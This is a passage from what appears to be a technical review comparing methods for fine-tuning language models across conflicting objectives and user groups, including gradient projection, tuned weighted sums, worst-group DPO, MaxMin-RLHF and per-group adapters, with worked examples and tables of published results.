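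The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness. A judge model gave PLC an average of 7.49 out of 10 and GAPO 7.03. GAPO is a reasonable example of strict conflict avoidance, but it ran with a quarter of PLC's learning rate and differed in other settings, so the gap may not be due to PLC's leniency. A cleaner test removed only the lenient rule from PLC. Rewards then levelled off at a lower value, but without the rule PLC becomes a weighted sum, which already allows one objective to get worse. The test therefore supports leniency over a weighted sum, but does not show that strict conflict avoidance stalls training.

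The results may also vary a lot from run to run. When Tan and colleagues trained on humour and helpfulness, changing $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the humour score from 0.97 to 1.69 and lowered the helpfulness score from 1.71 to 0.83. PLC's average score across the reward models was only 0.14 higher than GAPO's. To support the argument directly, an experiment would need to show an objective getting worse under PLC and then recovering to a level that strict methods never reach.

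### When the objectives are people

Developers usually have a few objectives but may have dozens of user groups. RACO and ORPG were tested on two objectives, PLC on up to three and ProSocialAlign on five. Adding groups can change how a method behaves, as well as how much computation it needs. With 50 equally weighted groups, RACO caps each group's share of the correction at 0.02. If CAGrad gave 90 per cent of the correction to the worst-off group and split the rest evenly, the cap would leave that group with about 17 per cent of the remaining correction. PLC changes even more. If 100 other equally weighted groups each gained 1 from a token, a single group's loss would count for a few billionths of its real size.

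Weights also mean different things for objectives and for groups of users. A weight of 0.2 on conciseness is a product decision, and it is sensible to respect it. If a group has a weight of 0.2 because it supplied a fifth of the data, the weight doesn't reflect how much protection its members should have, but clipping still makes their protection depend on the group's size.

Someone who gets a slightly less helpful answer may also get a safer one, which can be a reasonable trade-off for that person, so it makes some sense to average the scores on those two objectives. But when a model gets worse for one group and better for another, the people in the first group get nothing in return.

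Many of these studies judge a method by its frontier, the set of best trade-offs it reaches as the developer varies the weight given to each objective. A method can have a better frontier than another and still leave one group worse off than before training. Suppose a model initially satisfies groups A and B 60 per cent of the time each. One method can raise either group to 70 per cent, with the other at 45. A second method can raise either group to 75 per cent, with the other at 50. The second method has the better frontier, but one group still falls from 60 per cent to 50.

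Something similar happened in the mathematics experiment by Fang and colleagues. They summarised each frontier by its hypervolume, which here is the area covered by a model's combinations of accuracy and brevity. A rival method, GD²PO, raised the hypervolume from 0.493 to 0.513, although accuracy at the full length limit fell from 65.5 to 60.3 per cent. The hypervolume rose because answers became less than half as long, which outweighed the lost accuracy. If accuracy and brevity had been two groups of users, the hypervolume would have risen even though one group lost 5 points.

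## Is projection better than a well-chosen weighted sum?

The simplest alternative to projection is to train on a weighted sum of the group losses. CoCoA did as well with a weighted sum as with projection. RACO and the multilingual methods did better than their weighted-sum baselines, but the multilingual baseline used untuned weights. Sceptics argue that gradient methods often win such comparisons because researchers don't tune the weighted sum enough.

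The main sceptical studies, from 2022 and 2023, used image networks, simulated robots and small translation models, and none trained a language model on preferences. Their "groups" were therefore tasks, languages or kinds of picture.

### Translation with tuned weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and a second language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They used a small model so that the languages would compete for its capacity. For the weighted sum, they varied French's share of the training data from 10 to 90 per cent and tried six learning rates for each share, for a total of 54 models per language pair. They then trained the same network with PCGrad, MGDA and three other multi-task optimization methods.

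With Chinese and German, the special methods' results all fell on the trade-off curve from the weighted sums, so none improved on it. PCGrad and MGDA can change their weights at every step, but in most runs they hardly did.

With Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples to French's 41 million, the weighted sum did better on new sentences than the special methods. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results in both languages at once, while the special methods settled on nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how strongly each setting regularised Romanian.

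They also found that poor tuning can create the appearance of progress. On CelebA, a set of face pictures with 40 attributes to recognise, published error rates ranged from 8.71 to 9.99 per cent for the plain weighted sum and from 8.69 to 10.01 per cent for PCGrad. In the translation experiments, the choice of three learning rates to try changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. An advantage that holds across several seeds can therefore still come from tuning.

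### Regularisation, speed and memory

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) kept all the weights equal and improved the rest of the training with standard regularisers such as weight decay and early stopping. On three image datasets, no special method consistently beat the plain sum. Without the regularisers on CelebA, PCGrad and similar methods delayed overfitting much as weight decay does. This supports the suspicion that gradient surgery often works as a regulariser.

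Kurin and colleagues also repeated the Meta-World robot tasks, on which Yu and colleagues had reported PCGrad's largest gains. They normalised the rewards, stored more past experience and regularised the controller. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on ten tasks and came close to it on fifty, with no significant difference. One run on the fifty tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

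They prove that PCGrad always amounts to changing the loss weights, and that with more than two tasks its random order makes the weights random too. *MAdam* (2026) gives a simple formula for these weights,

$$w_i = 1 - \sum_{j\ \text{in conflict with}\ i} \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

which agrees with the earlier calculation for two groups. With three or more it can be wrong, because each projection changes the vector that the next one acts on. For the three gradients at 120 degrees, the formula gives equal weights and an update of zero, although PCGrad can move the model and harm one group.

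Equal weights are not always good enough. On street scenes, Xin and colleagues found that one task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's, and most of the best trade-offs came from weighting the larger loss below 0.2.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, extended the comparison to larger datasets and a range of model sizes. They identified memory as the main practical obstacle to gradient methods. They also found that conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling, so the number of conflicts was a poor predictor of the final result.

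The table shows the percentage accuracy they measured for a small network that classified six kinds of picture. They found the tuned weights by training 12 models in parallel. Every five passes through the data, the search replaced the worst quarter of the models with copies of the best quarter and slightly changed the copies' weights.

| Kind of picture | Equal weights | Tuned weights | PCGrad | CAGrad |
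|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 56.3 | 58.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| Infographics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Paintings | 41.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| Quick drawings | 60.7 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Photographs | 55.6 | 60.4 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| Sketches | 46.6 | 45.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Average | 46.8 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 |

PCGrad and CAGrad did worse than equal weights on all six kinds of picture, although Royer and colleagues note that neither method was designed for this kind of problem. Tuning the weights raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on sketches and on infographics, which already had the lowest score. In a wider network, infographics lost 2.3 points. The search ranked models by average accuracy, so it did not specifically penalize losses on any one kind of picture. If the kinds of picture were groups of users, the weights with the best average would have lowered accuracy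 for the group that already had the least accurate results.

### Trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach

There is also a theoretical objection to weighted sums, which a model with one parameter $\theta$ can illustrate. Suppose the two groups' losses are

$$L_A = 1 - e^{-(\theta-1)^2}, \qquad L_B = 1 - e^{-(\theta+1)^2}.$$

A's loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and B's at $\theta = -1$. Every value in between is Pareto optimal, because moving either way helps one group and harms the other.

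| $\theta$ | A's loss | B's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The balanced compromise at $\theta = 0$ has the highest average loss of the three. With equal weights, training that starts slightly to one side of it moves almost all the way to the end on that side. Other weights don't help, because at least one end always has a weighted loss of 0.49 or less. On a graph of A's loss against B's, the trade-off curve bulges away from the origin, and minimizing a weighted sum can only reach points near its ends.

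Between −1 and 1, the gradients are exactly opposed, so PCGrad and MGDA stay wherever they start, whether or not that point is the compromise.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that weighted sums generally miss some of the best trade-offs in simple linear networks. They study two extreme cases in which the network's shared layer is too narrow to fit every task: a single unit, and one unit fewer than there are tasks. In an experiment on predicting forces in a robot, they tried 100,000 random weightings of three tasks. The results clustered where the network did well on only one or two tasks, while MGDA found more balanced solutions. They did not test PCGrad. They accept the findings of Xin and colleagues, but argue that existing theory does not explain why weighted sums work so well in modern networks.

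Large models might avoid this problem in two ways. First, a model that can tell the groups apart can serve each one separately. In the example, it would use $\theta = 1$ for A and $\theta = -1$ for B, and both losses would be zero. Second, Hu and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can fit the training data of every task perfectly, so the trade-off curve shrinks to one point, which training with any positive weights can reach. This result covers only training data, so the groups' losses could still conflict on new prompts.

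If the model can't tell the groups apart, extra capacity can't remove their disagreement, but it may remove the bulge. DPO's loss is convex in the margin, so a model flexible enough to set every response's log-probability freely could reach every trade-off between the groups' DPO losses by changing the groups' weights, as with the single disputed pair, where A's weight determined the final preference probability. A small LoRA adapter may not be flexible enough.

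Hu and colleagues also propose training two models and choosing between them at random. Using $\theta = 1$ half the time and $\theta = -1$ the other half gives each group an expected loss of 0.49, which is lower than the 0.63 at the compromise. But users would get answers suited to the other group half the time.

### Finding the weights

The practical objection to a weighted sum is that searching for good weights takes a lot of compute. If weights can vary in steps of 0.05 and every group must have some weight, there are 19 possible weightings for two groups and 3,876 for five. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive. Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of weightings changed little with model size within a family, so a developer could search on a smaller model from the same family.

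Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, choose the weights during a single training run.

1. Start with equal weights and divide the first fifth of training into windows of 50 steps.
2. At the end of each window, use the recorded gradients to find the weights with the lowest condition number, and use those weights in the next window. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of weighted gradients.
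3. Average the weights from the last ten windows and keep them fixed for the rest of training.

With two groups, the condition number is lowest when the weighted gradients have equal length. In the running example, where $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1)$, that means giving A 3.16 times B's weight. PCGrad gives A almost the same relative weight, 3.08 times B's.

Yang and colleagues tested only vision tasks. The table shows the total percentage by which tasks did worse than they did in separate networks. This total leaves out tasks that improved, so gains on one task cannot offset losses on another. FairGrad is a newer gradient method.

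| Method | Driving (NuScenes) | Street scenes (CityScapes) | Indoor scenes (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.0 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| PCGrad | 4.4 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| FairGrad | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Best of 20 searched weightings | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| AutoScale | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 |

AutoScale came close to the searched weights on the first two datasets and did much better than PCGrad on all three. But on indoor scenes, FairGrad did less harm than either. The searched weights had a slightly better average there, so choosing weights by their average result may again have hidden harm to one task.

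### Newer tests on language models

The best weights may also change during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that no fixed weights can produce the best trade-offs when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own responses. It reports that adapting the weights gives better trade-offs in fewer steps.

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine methods, including MGDA but not PCGrad. They used reinforcement learning to train models to solve mathematics problems correctly, concisely and clearly. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy ended 42 points below its peak with MGDA and 14 points below with an ordinary weighted sum. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the weighted sum lost 20 points and was the only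 method whose loss of accuracy counted as interference. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the best method depends on the model.

COVER, an adaptive weighting method, raises an objective's weight when the responses that training favours no longer tend to score well on that objective. Over three runs on the Qwen2.5 model, it raised final accuracy from 35.8 to 43.5 per cent, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Accuracy's share of the total weight reached 74 per cent, so some of the gain may come from giving accuracy more weight, regardless of when that weight is added. Adaptive weighting can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 67 to 51 per cent under another such method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

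For DPO, Rao and Rachuri compared PCGrad with several weighted sums over three runs each. On their 1-billion-parameter model, scores for answering questions about images were 2.70 with PCGrad and 2.71 to 2.75 with the weighted sums. They also found a way to choose the weights that takes little compute. They estimated a weight of 0.92 for question answering from the numbers of tokens in the answers and images, and adaptive weights settled at about 0.93 within the first 200 of 1,000 steps. But on the smaller model, the weights that balanced the gradients made image generation worse than equal weights did.

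### Better results or less harm on the way?

Supporters of projection often claim both that it reaches better final trade-offs and that it limits harm to each group during training. The sceptical studies test only the first claim. They compare scores from one selected version of each model, which does not show whether performance on a task got worse during training.

In the running example, a small step avoids harming either group only if A's weight is between 3 and 3.33 times B's, and PCGrad's ratio is in this range. The range moves as the gradients change during training, and fixed weights can end up outside it. PCGrad recalculates its weights at every step, so with two groups it keeps its first-order protection, subject to the limits described earlier.

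In the one-parameter model, PCGrad can prevent harm to B and still end with a higher average loss than equal weights. If training starts at $\theta = 0.1$, A's loss is initially 0.56 and B's is 0.70. PCGrad leaves both unchanged, for an average of 0.63. Equal weights bring A's loss almost to zero but raise B's to 0.98, for an average of 0.49.

Harm during training affects users only if the developer releases intermediate versions or keeps updating a model that people already use.

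### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give every method the same computing budget for tuning. In the translation experiments, computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5, so a developer could train at least two weighted-sum models in the time PCGrad takes to train one. The developer should be able to use that time to search for group weights. Every method also needs a fine search over learning rates, regularisation and any settings of its own, such as RACO's $c$.

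Researchers should decide in advance how to choose among the tuned models and apply the same rule to every method. If the aim is to protect groups, they could reject any model that is worse than the starting model for any group on validation data, then pick the remaining model with the highest average. They should then rerun the chosen setup with several new seeds and report every group's result on test data, compared with the starting model and a model trained for that group alone. To test for harm during training, they also need each group's worst result at any checkpoint.

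One more baseline would show whether projection benefits from changing the weights during training. Researchers could record the average weight PCGrad gives each group, then train a new model with those weights fixed. If the new model does as well for every group, during training and at the end, a developer could use the fixed weights and avoid computing a separate gradient for each group throughout the run.

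## How does it compare with favouring the worst-off group or separating the parameters?

Gradient constraints are meant to keep the model from getting worse for any group, however well it served that group before fine-tuning. Worst-group training instead tries to improve the model for whichever group it serves worst, even if it gets worse for others. Developers can also give each group its own parameters, so that training for one group cannot change another group's model.

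### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the sum of the group losses with the largest one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_j\ L_j(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_j \alpha_j L_j(\theta),$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the largest loss. (The paper calls the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name.)

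The weights change gradually during training.

1. Draw a preference pair at random from the pooled data. Suppose it comes from group $j$, which supplied $N_j$ of the $N$ pairs.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \tfrac{N}{N_j}\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on the pair and $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the pair, multiplied by $\alpha_j \tfrac{N}{N_j}$.

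The factor $N/N_j$ makes up for small groups being drawn less often. Each update multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, so the weights depend on all past losses. If A's loss stayed at 0.4 and B's at 1.0, with $\eta_\alpha = 0.01$, B's weight would be about 1.8 times A's after 100 steps and 20 times after 500.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, this procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The result covers training a language model's last layer alone, but not full fine-tuning or training a LoRA adapter.

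Their method also puts the user's group in the prompt. They prove that if the model were flexible enough to treat each group's prompts separately, the best policy for the worst-off group would be the one that ordinary training aims for. Changing the weights can therefore help only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time.

The main test used survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes each margin towards a fixed target instead of ever higher. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries than ordinary IPO.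 The group-robust version raised the weights of two countries on which the model did poorly before preference training.

When groups differ only in size, fixed weights can achieve much of what the robust method does. In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, weighting each group in inverse proportion to its data came closer to the robust method in this case than when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues say the robust method offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

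### What the other groups can lose

The earlier disputed pair, on which the model cannot distinguish group A from group B, shows what worst-group training allows. Suppose the model initially assigns A's choice a preference probability of 0.9.

| Training | A's loss | B's loss | Preference probability for A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| No-harm constraint | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
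| Weighted sum, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.7 |
| Worst-group training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Worst-group training lowers B's loss by 1.61 and raises A's by 0.59. A no-harm constraint rules out the increase for A, so B's loss stays as high as before. Worst-group training gives the same result whatever the group sizes, so if A had 90 per cent of the users, the average loss per user would rise from 0.33 to 0.69.

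The two approaches are closer when the groups' losses are equal. As long as B is clearly worse off, the steepest way to lower the largest loss is to follow B's gradient alone. In the running example, with $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1)$, this raises A's loss by $3\eta$, three times as much as ordinary joint training does. Once the two losses are equal, the steepest direction is MGDA's update, which lowers both. (FedFV, described earlier, also favours groups with high losses, but through the order of its projections.)

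To limit the harm to other groups, Ramesh and colleagues propose a blend of the average and the worst loss,

$$(1-\chi)\sum_j \mu_j L_j + \chi \max_j L_j ,$$

with fixed group weights $\mu_j$ and a setting $\chi$ between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the disputed pair, training ends at a probability of 0.7 when $\chi = 0$ and 0.56 when $\chi = 0.2$. At any $\chi$ above about 0.29 it ends at 0.5, as if the average did not count. Small changes in $\chi$ can therefore matter a lot, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

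A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it well. If members of a group choose the group's usual answer only 60 per cent of the time, their DPO loss cannot fall below 0.67, whereas a group that agrees 95 per cent of the time can reach 0.20. Worst-group training would keep favouring the inconsistent group after it had nothing left to gain, and the other group's loss could rise as high as 0.67 without affecting the objective. Measuring each group's loss against that of a model trained for it alone would correct for this, but would require training a separate model for each group.

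Noisy estimates cause a related problem. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on mathematics using worst-group weights, with bins of prompts as the groups. The success rate on the worst bin rose from 33.9 per cent with ordinary training to 37.7 per cent, but the weights concentrated on about 12 bins. Correcting the estimates spread the weights over about 24 bins and raised the worst bin's success rate to 39.6 per cent. Worst-group training also assumes that each group's data stay representative. *TPO* (2026) points out that the standard objective covers changes in the mix of groups but not changes in the prompts or preferences within a group.

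*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for developers who have no group labels. It reduces the spread of losses across individual examples while protecting the average loss. When the gradient that reduces the spread conflicts with the gradient of the average loss, the method cancels the conflicting part, much like one-sided projection. Because it protects only the average, one group's loss can still rise. In tests on general prediction tasks, the method made results considerably fairer for models predicting numbers, but usually not for models predicting categories.

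### MaxMin-RLHF and small minorities

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to reward models. They fit several reward models to the comparisons, using an algorithm that alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting each group's model. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_j\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_j(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

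where $r_j$ is group $j$'s reward and the last term penalises distance from the reference model.

The case for separate reward models is that a single one learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much worse a group then does than under a policy trained for it alone. The bound is larger for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences. In a test on film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Training on a single reward model produced very positive reviews without regard to length.

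This approach also has drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. Comparing reward levels across groups is also questionable because, as Shirali and colleagues pointed out, shifting one group's rewards by an arbitrary constant can change which group counts as worst off.

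The method can also fail the groups it is meant to help. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is poor and reinforcement learning optimises the wrong target. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment and found that the minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20 per cent of the data.

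Mukherjee and colleagues' own method fits the reward models together. All groups share a layer that extracts features from a response, and each group has its own weights on those features. The majority's data on correctness, for example, can therefore improve the minority's reward model. They present an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the group's share. The bound cannot hold for very small groups, because each group's weights must still be learned from its own comparisons.

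They tested both methods with simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text but also valued conciseness. In mathematics, the majority mainly wanted short solutions, the minority mainly wanted long explanations, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's answers scored higher under the minority's scoring rule than those of a model trained on the true scores.

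| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 20%" over MaxMin is a difference of 20 percentage points in mathematics with a 5 per cent minority. MaxMin did unusually badly there, worse than with a 1 per cent minority, so part of the gain may be luck in fitting MaxMin's reward model. With minorities of 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin did better than the paper's method in mathematics. Sharing features seems to help a group with very little data, but can hold it back once there is enough data to learn that group's preferences separately.

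### Combining scores from many countries

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* compares worst-group scoring with other rules, using countries in the Pew Research Center's international surveys as the groups. In the ranking task, Gemma-2-2B ranked the answers to a survey question by popularity, and each country's predictor scored the ranking. The model gave the same ranking for every country, so it could not satisfy them all.

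The server merged the countries' scores into one reward by taking the lowest score, the average, the highest or an adaptive combination. The adaptive combination gives more weight to countries with low past scores, unless the current scores are similar. A country with a past score of 0.4 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.6.

The table shows the average and worst country scores after training with three reward formulas. All the scores are Borda scores, which give credit for each answer in the right place, with more credit for places near the top, up to a maximum of 1. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 0.50 and the worst was 0.41.

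| Rule | Borda reward: average, worst | Kendall reward: average, worst | Exact-match reward: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.44 |
| Highest score | 0.54, 0.45 | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.61, 0.45 | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.42 |

Rewarding the lowest score never gave the worst-served country the best result. One possible reason is that the server took the lowest score separately for each question. The lowest-scoring country can change from question to question, so this rule favours answers that no country scores very low, not necessarily answers that help the country with the worst overall results. MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, averages over prompts before it compares groups.

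The adaptive rule had the highest average with the Borda reward, but plain averaging did better for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst score, but that is its average. Many of the differences are only 0.01 to 0.03, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs.

### A separate adapter for each group

If each group has its own LoRA adapter and the base model is frozen, training on B's preferences cannot change A's answers. This holds for any step size and optimiser, unlike the guarantees of PCGrad and GEM.

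Training and storing a separate adapter for each group takes moderate compute and storage. Zhao and colleagues trained each of their demographic adapters on one processor in under three hours, so 50 groups would take at most 150 processor-hours. At the adapter size used in earlier estimates, 50 adapters would take up about 8 GB, half as much as an 8-billion-parameter model.

A shortage of data is the bigger problem. People belong to several groups at once, and a developer who divided users by four characteristics with three values each would need 81 adapters. With 10,000 preference pairs spread evenly, each adapter would have only about 120. Separate training also rules out sharing data across groups, and that sharing helped Swahili in the translation example and Gemma in the ConGrad experiments. CoCoA's shared adapter kept most of the benefit of ten separate ones.

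The system must also know which adapter to use. A separately trained model has no setting for preferences, so changing the preference means switching to another model, as *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) notes for models specialised by objective. If a user's group is unknown, the system must use the base model or guess which adapter fits. Even with the right adapter, people get answers that suit a typical member of their group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing whether such models amplify stereotypes and how well they reflect the range of views within each group.

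Developers can separate only some of the parameters. SharedRep-RLHF has a shared feature layer and a small set of weights, often called a head, for each group. Training one group's head cannot affect another group, but training the shared layer for one group can still harm another.

### Starting from a shared model

Each user can also start with a shared model and train their own copy. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that a shared model can be a very good starting point even when its own predictions are no better than chance.

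They studied reward models and did not train a language model to generate answers. Their 40 simulated users fell into four groups, according to whether they wanted elementary or PhD-level explanations and whether they wanted humorous or serious ones. They built the shared model with FedAvg, which averages the users' locally trained models, and each user then fine-tuned a private copy. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after ten steps of this private training, first with ten users in each group and then with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5.

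| Starting model | Equal groups, before | Equal groups, after | Unequal groups, before | Unequal groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.45 | 52.15 | 59.85 | 60.50 |
| One model per true group | 92.20 | 91.45 | 92.10 | 91.50 |
| Shared federated model | 50.40 | 93.45 | 61.80 | 61.75 |
| Shared, equal sampling of groups | – | – | 54.95 | 92.35 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to averaging. All users need the model to distinguish elementary explanations from advanced ones, and averaging reinforces that shared skill. It also cancels the users' opposite preferences, which leaves the model close to undecided. When the shared model was wrong, its scores favoured the wrong response by only 2.3 on average, compared with 15.8 for the model trained on pooled data, so a few steps could reverse the error. The cancellation prevents one model from satisfying opposed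 groups, but it also makes the model easy to adapt to each of them.

With unequal groups, the shared model was biased towards the majority, and ten private steps were too few to correct it. Sampling users equally from each group corrected the bias. Kim and colleagues' full method, FedGD, finds groups without labels by training several models and assigning each user to the one that best fits their data. In this test it recovered the four true groups exactly. Training the ordinary shared model for 400 rounds instead of 200 also helped. It then reached 90.55 per cent after ten private steps, so the imbalance had mostly delayed learning.

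The benefit was much smaller with real people. On summaries judged by 34 annotators, FedGD reached 64.4 per cent after 240 private steps, compared with 63.0 for the ordinary shared model and 54.6 for users who trained alone. Sharing clearly helped, but the 1.4-point difference between the two shared models could be chance, since the results come from one run and a test of 1,700 comparisons. Real annotators also disagree less neatly than simulated users with opposite tastes.

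### When user diversity helps learning

Evidence for personalisation is mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites studies in which it beat ordinary training and others in which ordinary training did as well or better. He asks when a system can learn individual preferences efficiently, using the same structure as SharedRep-RLHF. User $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

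$$R_i(x,y) = \langle \lambda_i,\ \phi(x,y)\rangle ,$$

where $\phi$ lists features that all users share and $\lambda_i$ is the user's head.

The system has to learn both parts from people's choices. If every user gives length and formality the same relative weight, it can learn only a fixed combination of the two features. It can learn both features if some users care mainly about length and others mainly about formality. Kang's condition is that the users' heads together cover every direction in the features that could change someone's best response. Heads that span the whole feature space meet this condition, but that requires at least as many different heads as features, so three groups with one head each could not span ten features.

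Regret is the reward users lose because the system recommends something other than their best response. Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs if the condition holds, and that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions if the condition fails.

However, the second result may never apply. Kang assumes that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that in each model every user's best response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. Under those assumptions, two models that share the same heads and fit everyone's choices equally well must also recommend the same responses. The diversity condition therefore seems to hold automatically, and Kang does not list it as a requirement in his guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset.

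Kang also ran simulations with 10 users and 10 features, and regret levelled off as predicted. The simulations did not include a language model or a case with too little diversity. The theory gives a plausible reason to collect data from people with different tastes, but it does not show when a personalised model will beat a shared one.

### Promises, data, costs and failures

The approaches differ in what they offer a group and in the information they require about users. The version of group-robust DPO that Ramesh and colleagues tested also needs the user's group in the prompt.

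| Approach | What it offers a group | Data needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad or GEM | Protection from harm at each step, to first order and within the limits described earlier | Current or stored examples from each group | Extra gradients and memory | Harm builds up through drift, or the worst-off group stays where it is |
| Fixed weighted sum | A chosen amount of influence | Group labels for the training data | Searching for weights | Larger groups outweigh smaller ones |
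| Group-robust DPO | The lowest possible worst-group loss | Group labels for the training data | A group weight to update at each step | Other groups get worse, or an inconsistent group takes most of the weight |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The highest possible worst-group reward | Enough comparisons to fit each group's reward model | Several reward models and reinforcement learning | A small group's reward model is wrong |
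| Separate adapters | No effect from other groups' training | Enough pairs for each group, and the user's group at the time of use | One adapter per group | Small groups learn little, or users get the wrong adapter |
| Shared start, private training | A model fitted to one user | Some comparisons from every user | A short training run per user | The shared start leans too far towards the majority |
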